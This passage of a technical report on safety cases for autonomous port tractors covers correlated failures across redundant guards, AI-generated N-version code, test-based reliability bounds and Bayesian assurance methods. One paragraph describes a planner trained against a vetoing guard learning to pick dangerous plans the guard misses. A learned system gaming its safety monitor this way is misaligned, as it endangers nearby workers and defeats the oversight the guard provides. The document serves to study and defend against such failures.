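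The critics' study may even support the opposite view, suggested by Knight and Leveson, that testing catches the unusual faults first and leaves the shared ones. Developers found another identical pair among the 11 faults that emerged after acceptance, a much higher proportion than before, though the numbers are tiny. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

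Redundancy reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When three of their programs voted, the average failure probability fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. But multiplying the individual failure rates as if the programs failed independently gives about 0.000001. An engineer who relied on that figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 40.

### Correlated errors in AI models

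Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, they failed on exactly the same tests.

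Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio only 419. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the technique is useful. However, voting mainly removed the failures of unusually bad programs, and a trio still failed when two of its members shared the common mistake. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, one well-chosen program would have done as well as the best trio.

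*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting between five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, which is discouraging for a guard that has to work in unusual situations.

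Errors in answering questions overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models gave the same answer more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks, and Kim and colleagues measured how often two models made the same mistake once both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often both failed the same test.

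The first measure matters most for voting, because a majority that shares a mistake outvotes a model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

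For the tractor, whether the planner and the action guard fail together matters more than whether they make the same mistake. If both miss a mechanic, she is in danger even if they mistake her for different things. None of these language-model studies measured how often two pedestrian detectors miss the same person. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures for groups of detectors that assess errors by object instead of by image. This matters because two detectors can both make an error in one image, with one missing a pallet and the other a person, while at least one of them detects each object. The port would need such figures for its own pair of detectors in its own yard.

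### The beta-factor method

Hardware engineers often allow for common causes with a single number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that would also disable its twin. If each of two components has a pfd of *p*, the chance that both fail on a demand is roughly:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. Suppose the port fits two identical scanners, each with a pfd of 10⁻³, and 5% of their failures have a shared cause. The first term is 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the second is only 9 × 10⁻⁷. The pair therefore has a pfd of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the 10⁻⁶ found by multiplying the two scanners' pfds. A third identical scanner would hardly help, because this simple model assumes that a shared cause disables them all.

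An annex to IEC 61508 gives a method for choosing β. Engineers score a design on factors such as how far apart the components are, whether they use different technology and whether different people maintain them. They then look up the total score in a table to find β, which for sensors is between 1% and 10%. The method covers hardware, where the usual shared causes of failure are heat, damp, vibration, power surges and maintenance mistakes.

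These tables are poorly suited to learned components. Separating cables and cabinets does not stop two neural networks trained on the same images from making the same mistakes. Their failures depend on their inputs and can coincide even when every part is working. The right value can also differ greatly between pairs of programs that were developed in similar ways. All of program 7's failures coincided with failures of program 12, while almost none of program 3's did, although a table based on their development would have given both pairs the same score. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single number could describe an overlap that changes from one input to the next.

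The port could still use β if it measured the shared fraction on its own components. It would have to repeat the measurement after retraining them, since a value measured on the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

### Reworking the tractor's budget for rain

The budget gives the backup guard a pfd of 10⁻³. Suppose heavy rain causes people to be missing from the shared picture and also weakens the guard's laser. Suppose too that the port has already lowered the speed limit for wet surfaces, so the rain affects only the sensors. The table shows what happens to 100,000 dangerous plans.

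| Weather | Dangerous plans | Action guard misses | Backup guard would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other weather | 95,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Across all the dangerous plans, the action guard misses one in ten and the backup guard one in a thousand, exactly as the budget requires. Tests of each guard alone would therefore find nothing wrong. But in operation the backup guard has to act only on the 10,000 plans that the action guard misses, and these include all 100 of its own failures. Its pfd on those demands is 10⁻², so the expected rate of serious collisions is:

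10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This rate is ten times the target, or one collision a century across the fleet instead of one in a thousand years. The port would have the same rate without the action guard, which adds nothing to safety in this example because it fails on every plan that the backup guard would miss. The strict analyst was therefore right to give the action guard no credit.

In this example, all of the backup guard's failures have a cause in common with the action guard, and using a β of 5% from a table would not have revealed the problem. If only 5% of the failures had a common cause and the rest coincided by chance, the collision rate would be 1.45 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

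In the tractor's budget, a collision requires the action guard to have failed first, so the backup guard's conditional pfd applies to every demand it faces. Conditional figures matter less in some other models. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) gives a vehicle's driving policy one failure rate when perception has worked and a higher one when it has failed. The higher rate had little effect in that model because perception rarely failed and the policy could cause accidents without a perception failure.

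The port could stop the tractors in heavy rain, which would remove the first row of the table and all 100 failures. The safety argument would then depend partly on a rain detector. If the detector missed one in ten of the dangerous periods, ten failures would remain among the 100,000 plans, and the collision rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, exactly the target. The port could instead fit the backup guard with a sensor that works better in rain, such as radar, provided that tests confirm it performs better on the demands that the action guard misses.

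### Why retraining changes what a guard catches

A guard's coverage, the share of dangerous plans it stops, depends on the planner as well as the guard, because the planner determines which dangerous plans occur. Suppose version 4 of the planner produces 1,000 dangerous plans in ten million hours. In 900 of them, the planner has correctly located a person but passes too close, and the action guard vetoes all 900. In the other 100, the shared picture omits the person, and the guard stops none of them.

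| | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans in ten million hours | 1,000 | 145 | 1,000 |
| Plans the action guard misses | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Action guard's pfd | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Collisions per hour, if the backup guard's pfd is 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Version 5 has learned to keep its distance from people it can locate. This removes 855 of the 900 dangerous plans that the guard would have stopped anyway, so the planner's rate of dangerous plans is about seven times lower but the tractor is no safer. An analyst who combined the new rate with the old pfd of 0.1 would claim 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour, which is seven times too low.

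Version 6 is more dangerous than version 4, although both produce the same number of dangerous plans and the guard's code has not changed. Version 6 would pass a test that only counts dangerous plans.

Training can also teach a planner to exploit the guard's weaknesses. If the port trains the planner with the action guard switched on and penalises every veto, the planner will learn to avoid vetoes. It can do this by driving safely or by choosing dangerous plans that the guard does not catch. The port should therefore measure the action guard's pfd again for each new version, using the dangerous plans that version produces. The backup guard needs the same check, since the demands that reach it will also have changed.

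### When layers disappear and fleets stop

The Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had three possible defences besides good planning. Uber's own software could brake, the Volvo had its manufacturer's automatic emergency braking, and an operator sat behind the wheel. Uber's software had unstable perception, so it never correctly predicted the woman's path, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms. The operator was looking at her phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled Volvo's system whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two from interfering.

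An analyst who gave each of the three layers a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1 would have multiplied them and claimed a combined pfd of 10⁻³. But Volvo's system had a pfd of 1 because it was off. The operator's attention also depended on the software she was supervising, since uneventful driving makes people less attentive. If her true pfd was 0.5, the combined pfd would have been 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.05, which is 50 times the claim. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an analyst has to check whether each layer is switched on and how the other layers affect it.

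A shared cause can also affect many vehicles at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across a large part of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. The power cut produced so many requests that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Stopping to ask is sensible when one light is broken, but it works badly when hundreds fail together because all the cars depend on the same staff.

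The port's remote supervisor faces the same risk on a smaller scale. If a power cut stopped all 20 tractors and each needed ten minutes of her attention, the last would wait three hours and 20 minutes. The port could keep extra staff on call or let tractors restart only in small groups.

A power cut could also increase the number of demands while it weakens the guards. The yard lights go out, the cameras see less, and people walk into the lanes to find out what has happened. Suppose this lasts for ten of a tractor's 5,000 hours a year. During those hours, the planner produces dangerous plans ten times as often as usual, the action guard misses half of them, and the backup guard misses one in a hundred of the rest. The contribution to the average collision rate is:

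0.002 × 10⁻³ × 0.5 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour

Ten hours a year would use up the port's entire target. A safer rule would be to stop every tractor as soon as the lights fail and keep it stopped until someone has checked the lanes.

### The order of a dependent-failure analysis

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers who use redundancy also look for ways the redundant parts could fail together, and change the design to prevent such failures. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this dependent-failure analysis. It covers both common causes and cascading failures, in which one component's failure makes another fail. The port could carry out the analysis in the following order.

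1. **List every claim of independence.** The analyst goes through the safety case and marks each place where it multiplies probabilities or counts a second layer as protection. For the tractor, these include the product of the three figures in the budget.

2. **Find what each pair of layers shares.** The analyst starts from the design checklist, then adds the surroundings, such as rain and darkness, and the demands that would be hard for any design.

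3. **Describe how each shared item could defeat both layers.** "Weather" is too vague to test. "Heavy rain removes people from the shared picture and hides them from the scanner" tells engineers what to reproduce. The analyst also asks whether one layer could disable another, as when a false trip leads an operator to switch off a guard.

4. **Estimate the conditional probability.** The analyst needs the chance that the second layer fails on demands that have already defeated the first. Injected faults and recorded near misses can supply those demands. Without evidence, the cautious assumption is that the second layer always fails when the first does.

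5. **Remove the cause or pay for it in the budget.** Engineers can separate the layers, fit a different kind of sensor, or keep the tractor out of the conditions that affect both. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to weigh the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and the extra openings it may give an attacker. If the cause remains, its conditional probability goes into the calculation.

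6. **Recalculate, and repeat after every relevant change.** Retraining the planner, replacing a scanner or opening a footpath can each create a new dependence. The port should also compare the result with its logs. If both guards miss the same simulated person more often than the analysis predicts, the analyst has overlooked a shared cause and has to return to the second step.

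## What test records and combined layers can certify

After allowing for shared causes, the port needs evidence for each figure in its budget. The most direct evidence is a record of failure-free tests or working hours. Such a record can support the figure for a single layer but not the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole tractor, so the port also needs a sound way to combine the layers.

### How much a clean record proves

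Suppose testers place obstacles in the tractor's path *n* times and the backup guard stops it every time. If the guard's true pfd is *p* and the demands are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The port can reject a value of *p* with 95% confidence if that value would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time. For a pfd of 10⁻³, this means:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

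The port therefore needs 2,995 demands without a failure. For any small *p*, the number is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. At one demand every five minutes, the tests would take about 250 hours, which is feasible on a track. Real demands reach the guard about once a year across the fleet, so waiting for them would take about 3,000 years.

A guard that only just meets its target would probably not pass. A guard with a true pfd of 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of a clean record, and one with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 74% chance, so the manufacturer has to build a guard much better than the budget requires. If the guard fails once, the port needs about 4,700 demands in total. If engineers then repair it, they should start counting again because the repaired guard is a different one.

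If failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which gives *t* ≥ 3 ÷ λ. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁸ serious collisions per hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without one. The port's fleet drives 100,000 hours a year, so the fleet would need 3,000 years.

Two papers made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

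The port can still test each layer's figure separately. Testing the planner's rate of 10⁻⁴ dangerous plans per hour requires 30,000 hours without a dangerous plan. The fleet would log those hours in less than four months, with the guards switched on and fixed cameras to reveal dangerous plans. Testing the action guard's pfd of 10⁻¹ requires the guard to catch only 29 dangerous plans in a row, and the fleet would produce that many in about three years. But separate tests don't justify multiplying the three figures.

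### Testing the right mix of demands

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider this kind of testing feasible for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) down to about 10⁻⁴, provided that testers select each kind of demand as often as it occurs in operation and have a sound way to tell whether the system responded correctly.

The first condition is easy to break. In the earlier rain example, heavy rain accounts for 5% of the planner's dangerous plans but half of those that get past the action guard. Suppose testers follow the 5% figure and stage about 150 of their 2,995 demands in heavy rain. A guard that misses 1% of people in heavy rain and nobody in other weather would have a 22% chance of passing every test. In service it would fail on 0.5% of its demands, five times its budget.

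Learned components make the problem worse because their performance depends strongly on conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability for all conditions rarely suits them. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as a windy night with rain, and estimate the failure probability and its uncertainty separately for each. They then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. The separate estimates show engineers which situations have little evidence. In the port's tests, for example, 150 demands in heavy rain without a failure support a claimed pfd no lower than about 2% in that weather.

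Estimating the failure probability separately for each situation requires more tests. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations, so testing 2,995 demands in each would require about 24,000 demands in total. The method also assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation, which may be wrong if "rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

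The failure-free bound leaves out everything the port knows about how engineers built the guard, but Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor states a prior, which describes how likely she considers each possible pfd before the tests, and then updates it with the results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and a calculation finds the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable answer. Suppose she is 90% confident before testing that the guard's pfd is no more than 10⁻⁴, and can say nothing about the other 10%. In the worst case, the 90% lies exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the 10% lies just above 10⁻³, the limit she wants to establish. After *n* clean demands, her confidence that the pfd is no more than 10⁻³ is at least:

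0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after 830 demands, compared with 2,995 for the simpler method. The saving depends heavily on her initial confidence.

| Confidence before testing that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| None | No number is enough |

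An assessor who starts with a prior belief of 50% needs more tests than one who ignores prior belief, because the calculation uses the worst case for everything she leaves unstated.

For conventional software, the initial confidence comes from hazard analysis, a checked specification and a review or proof of the code. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assessor who is 95% confident that such work has left no dangerous faults. After *n* hours without a failure, she can expect another 10*n* failure-free hours. They combine this with bootstrapping, in which the developer needs confidence only in the next stage of operation. If the first year involves 10⁵ hours, 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing may be enough, and the first year's record then supports operating a larger fleet in the second.

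Most of the confidence in this example comes from the prior. A system without faults survives any length of time, so before any testing the assessor is already 95% confident that the system will survive the next 10*n* hours. In the worst case, *n* clean hours raise this only to about 96%. The tests add more confidence over shorter periods. After the same *n* clean hours, she can be at least 98.7% confident in the next *n* hours and at least 99.8% confident in the next *n*/10 hours. The port would therefore gain most from bootstrapping if it added tractors slowly, so that each stage was short compared with the experience so far.

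### Whether learned components qualify

Reviewers cannot check a learned planner's weights the way they can check the backup guard's braking rule, so the usual source of prior confidence is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with learned components may be ineligible for conservative Bayesian inference. The mathematics would still work, but the assessor could not justify the prior confidence she put into it.

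Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, are more willing to apply the method. They study a driverless car's monitor, which either allows the planner's proposal or intervenes, and treat it as a classifier that can make two kinds of error. They suggest that an assessor could base her prior on independent tests, development records and experience with comparable classifiers, using established methods to turn expert judgement into probabilities.

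Such evidence is plausible for modest targets. The port could compare a new planner with its predecessors and defensibly judge whether it produces a dangerous plan in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Such evidence is much less plausible for tiny failure probabilities. Salako and Muhammad's worked example starts with 90% confidence that the monitor errs no more than about once in 10¹⁰ decisions. They call their targets illustrative, and they cite studies that found persistent errors in the best pedestrian detectors of the time.

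### Missing detail and changed conditions

Operating records often omit details that affect the calculation. Salako and Muhammad examine logs that record a failure but not its type. At the port, a log might show that the action guard made a mistake, but not whether it vetoed a safe plan or passed a dangerous one.

Leaving out the type of error makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can make a very large difference after one. Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in the monitor and it then errs. If she ignores the type of error, a limited number of further successes restores her confidence. If she knows the type, and her prior limits only the total error rate, no number of successes can restore it. Her prior allows for the possibility that a good monitor never misses a danger and only raises false alarms. A single miss rules out that good monitor, and the worst-case calculation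 then treats all the successes as luck.

An assessor can avoid this result if she has evidence that neither type of error can be arbitrarily rare, but recovery may still take a long time. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes and then needs about 10¹³ more to recover, roughly a thousand times as many as the analysis without failure types suggests. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence. It would be easier for the port to record the type of each failure when it happens.

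They also examine trials that may not be independent. In that case, confidence rises with each success at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a poor monitor can also have a very long run of successes while conditions stay easy. If the port staged all 2,995 demands in one dry week with the same dummy, it would have much less evidence than 2,995 independent trials would provide.

When operating conditions change, developers commonly either reuse all of an old test record or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the record partial credit. In its example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability per scenario is no more than 10⁻⁴ in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. She wants to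 show that the summer failure probability is no more than 10⁻³.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, her confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, the same increase she would get from roughly 120 extra summer scenarios. More winter scenarios would add little, because her doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable limits how much they can raise her confidence.

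The 90% figure needs careful support. In the example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. The car therefore meets fewer known difficulties in summer, but it may meet new ones, such as low sun or more people outdoors. The method also assumes that the car stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The port could use the method when it moves version 4 to a second yard, but not when it replaces version 4 with version 5.

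### Combining a reliable layer with a possibly perfect one

None of these methods shows how often two layers fail together. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for systems with one very simple layer. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, and had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

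They call a channel perfect if it will never fail dangerously because of its design, however long it operates. The probability of non-perfection (pnp) is an assessor's probability that the channel contains any design fault that could make it fail dangerously. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument then has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
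2. If B is perfect, it does not fail, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B contains a fault does not depend on the current demand, so knowing that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on it.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

system pfd ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B

Multiplying two probabilities of failure on demand would be wrong because some demands are hard for both channels. But the difficulty of a demand doesn't affect whether B's design contains a fault, so it doesn't link A's failure to B's imperfection.

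The bound holds only under strict conditions. "Perfect" means free of dangerous failures in the world. A proof that the code matches its specification doesn't establish this, because the specification itself may be wrong. The two channels must also share as little as possible, including the mechanism that combines them. If testers find a single dangerous design fault in B, the claim of perfection is false, and Littlewood and Rushby say the developer must then replace the whole channel.

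An assessor also doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, and her doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, she may begin to suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, *C*, and assume that if a shared fault exists, the system always fails:

system pfd ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × pfd of A × pnp of B

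Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for the pfd and 10⁻² for the pnp. Adding *C* to the product of the other two gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both the pfd and the pnp to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that *C* sets the limit. They say that claims of extreme reliability may deserve scepticism, or that their method may be too cautious because *C* combines real shared faults with uncertainty about how the assessor's beliefs are related.

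### Doubt about both numbers

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a bound that doesn't require the assessor to say how her doubts about the two claims are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

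The remaining 15% could include almost any pfd, even a very high one. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident in a claim about B. She can then be 90% confident that the system's pfd is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but her expected pfd could be as high as 0.05, because both doubts might be justified at once and the system might then fail every time. If she can also be certain that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and that the chance of B falling short is no more than 10⁻¹, the expected pfd falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Certainty about modest limits can therefore be more useful than partial confidence in a stronger claim.

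They also address a problem with testing for perfection. A long clean record might mean that B is perfect, or that it has a fault too rare to have appeared. In the worst case, even an endless clean record can't raise the assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, meaning a pfd so small that the system would probably never fail in its lifetime. If ε is that small pfd, and the pnp now refers to quasi-perfection, the bound becomes:

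system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − pnp of B) + pfd of A × pnp of B

Test results can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one example that starts with little confidence in B, 100,000 demands without failure reduce the system's bound only from 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, and ten million reduce it to about 10⁻⁶.

### False activation and the wrong rule

A second layer can also act when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk by adding the harm from missed demands to the harm from needless activations by either channel. Demands are rare, which keeps the first harm low. But a faulty guard can activate needlessly at any moment, so the second harm is low only if such activations are rare or do little damage.

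A monitor can do harm by rejecting correct readings, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. While the pilots were trying to recover from a stall, a monitor received correct readings that the aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. It was set to treat such readings as implausible, so it classified them as a failed data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a time.

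The monitor worked exactly as specified, so a claim that it was perfect would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers have to measure how well a monitored property represents the real danger as a reliability figure, not as perfection, because the match varies from one demand to the next. On the tractor, the guard's program might be perfect while its scanner fails to detect dark clothing. The port has to count such misses in the guard's pfd, because the guard's pnp does not cover them.

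Reducing false alarms carelessly can suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to trigger false alarms.

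### What the tractor's backup guard needs

Littlewood and Rushby adapt their bound to a system that operates continuously under a monitor. The system's rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the operating channel's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's pnp, plus the rate of failures from shared mechanisms. In the tractor, the planner and action guard together are the operating channel, and they let through one dangerous plan every 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour).

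With a test every 1,000 hours, unnoticed hardware faults use 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the backup guard's allowance of 10⁻³. Leaving shared causes and sensing limits aside for the moment, the expected rate of serious collisions is at most:

10⁻⁵ × (5 × 10⁻⁴ + pnp)

To meet the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the guard's pnp must be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴.

| pnp of the backup guard | Expected serious collisions per hour | Compared with the target |
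|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | About ten times too high |
| 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% too high |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | Meets it exactly |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% below it |

Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, so 5 × 10⁻⁴ is possible but demanding. They also admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. To establish 5 × 10⁻⁴ by counting, the port would need about 6,000 similar guards from the same development process, all known to be free of dangerous faults. In practice, the figure is an expert's judgement based on the guard's simplicity, its specification and any proofs.

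Unlike an average failure rate, a pnp is the probability that the guard's design, which all 20 tractors share, contains a dangerous fault. At a pnp of 10⁻², there is a 99% chance that only hardware faults remain and the collision rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. There is a 1% chance that the design is faulty and, in the worst case, the guard misses every demand. The port's top claim requires only 95% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a pnp of 10⁻² would satisfy its wording, assuming the other figures are certain. The expected rate across both cases would still be about ten times too high, so the port should state both the confidence level and the expected rate.

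The bound also assumes that a faulty guard always fails, so it does not use the guard's test results. Suppose the pnp is 10⁻² and the guard has passed 2,995 demands. The remaining fault that would add most to the expected pfd is one that affects about one demand in 3,000, which has a 37% chance of going undetected in the tests. It would add only about 0.01 × 0.37 ÷ 3,000, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The port could then meet its target without a pnp as low as 5 × 10⁻⁴.

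That calculation is valid only if the tests match the demands that get past the action guard. If testers never placed a dummy on the ground, no test would have revealed a fault that affects people lying down. The port can therefore defend either a very small pnp or a larger one together with the claim that its tests were representative.

Neither approach covers shared causes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that both teams' hazard list omits people lying beside trailers. The tractor meets someone on foot every ten hours, and one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying down. If neither guard detects such people and the tractor hits 5% of them, the expected rate rises by:

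0.02 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This small doubt about a document would use up the whole target. The port must also allow for sensing limits. If the scanner misses one person in 10,000 because of dark clothing, the port has to reduce the permitted pnp from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁴.

### What a large fleet's crash record shows

Developers of driverless cars can also point to their record on public roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares the crash rates of Waymo's cars driving without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025, to those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or a death.

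This is good evidence about crashes that cause injuries, which are common enough to count. The result for serious injuries is less precise because it depends on far fewer crashes. The record is too short to show much about deaths alone. At a little over 10 deaths per billion miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and more than half the time they would cause none. Waymo passed 100 million miles later in 2025, but even with no deaths, it would need about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human average, and about 3 billion to show that the rate is ten times lower.

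The comparison is also limited as evidence for a safety case. Beating the human average is easier than matching a competent and careful driver. Waymo changed its software during the period, so the record covers a series of versions instead of just the current one. The record also doesn't separate the planner's contribution from that of any protective layers. Because the authors work for Waymo, the results would be stronger evidence if independent researchers reproduced them.

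This driving record would give the port very little evidence, because it comes from a different vehicle on different roads and covers too few hours. At an average of 25 mph, 56.7 million miles is about 2.3 million hours. Even with no serious collisions, that would support a claimed rate no lower than about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 130 times the port's target.

### The strongest claim for each design

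The table applies these limits to four designs for the tractor. The figures assume that the planner produces one dangerous plan every 10,000 hours and that every such plan would cause a serious collision if no guard acted.

| Design | Strongest claim | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation tests only, no guard | About 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour, for one software version in the conditions the simulator models | Simulator errors and situations it leaves out |
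| Guard that shares the planner's perception | About 10⁻⁵ per hour, if tests with faulty pictures confirm a pfd of 10⁻¹ | It can't protect anyone missing from the shared picture, so a strict analyst would allow only 10⁻⁴ |
| Guard with its own learned perception | About 10⁻⁵ per hour after 29 real dangerous plans without a miss | Smaller figures need many more representative demands, and retraining either system restarts the count |
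| Assured backup guard, added to the shared-perception guard | An expected 10⁻⁸ per hour, if hardware faults and the pnp each contribute no more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ | It covers only hazards its sensors can detect, and shared causes need their own allowance |

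## Finding gaps in the argument before and after approval

The port now has a figure for each layer and an argument that connects the figures. Somebody who did not write the argument should try to find flaws in it before anyone relies on it, because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

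### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason a claim in a safety case, or a step in its argument, might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from the evidence to the claim, so the claim could be false even if everything supporting it were true.

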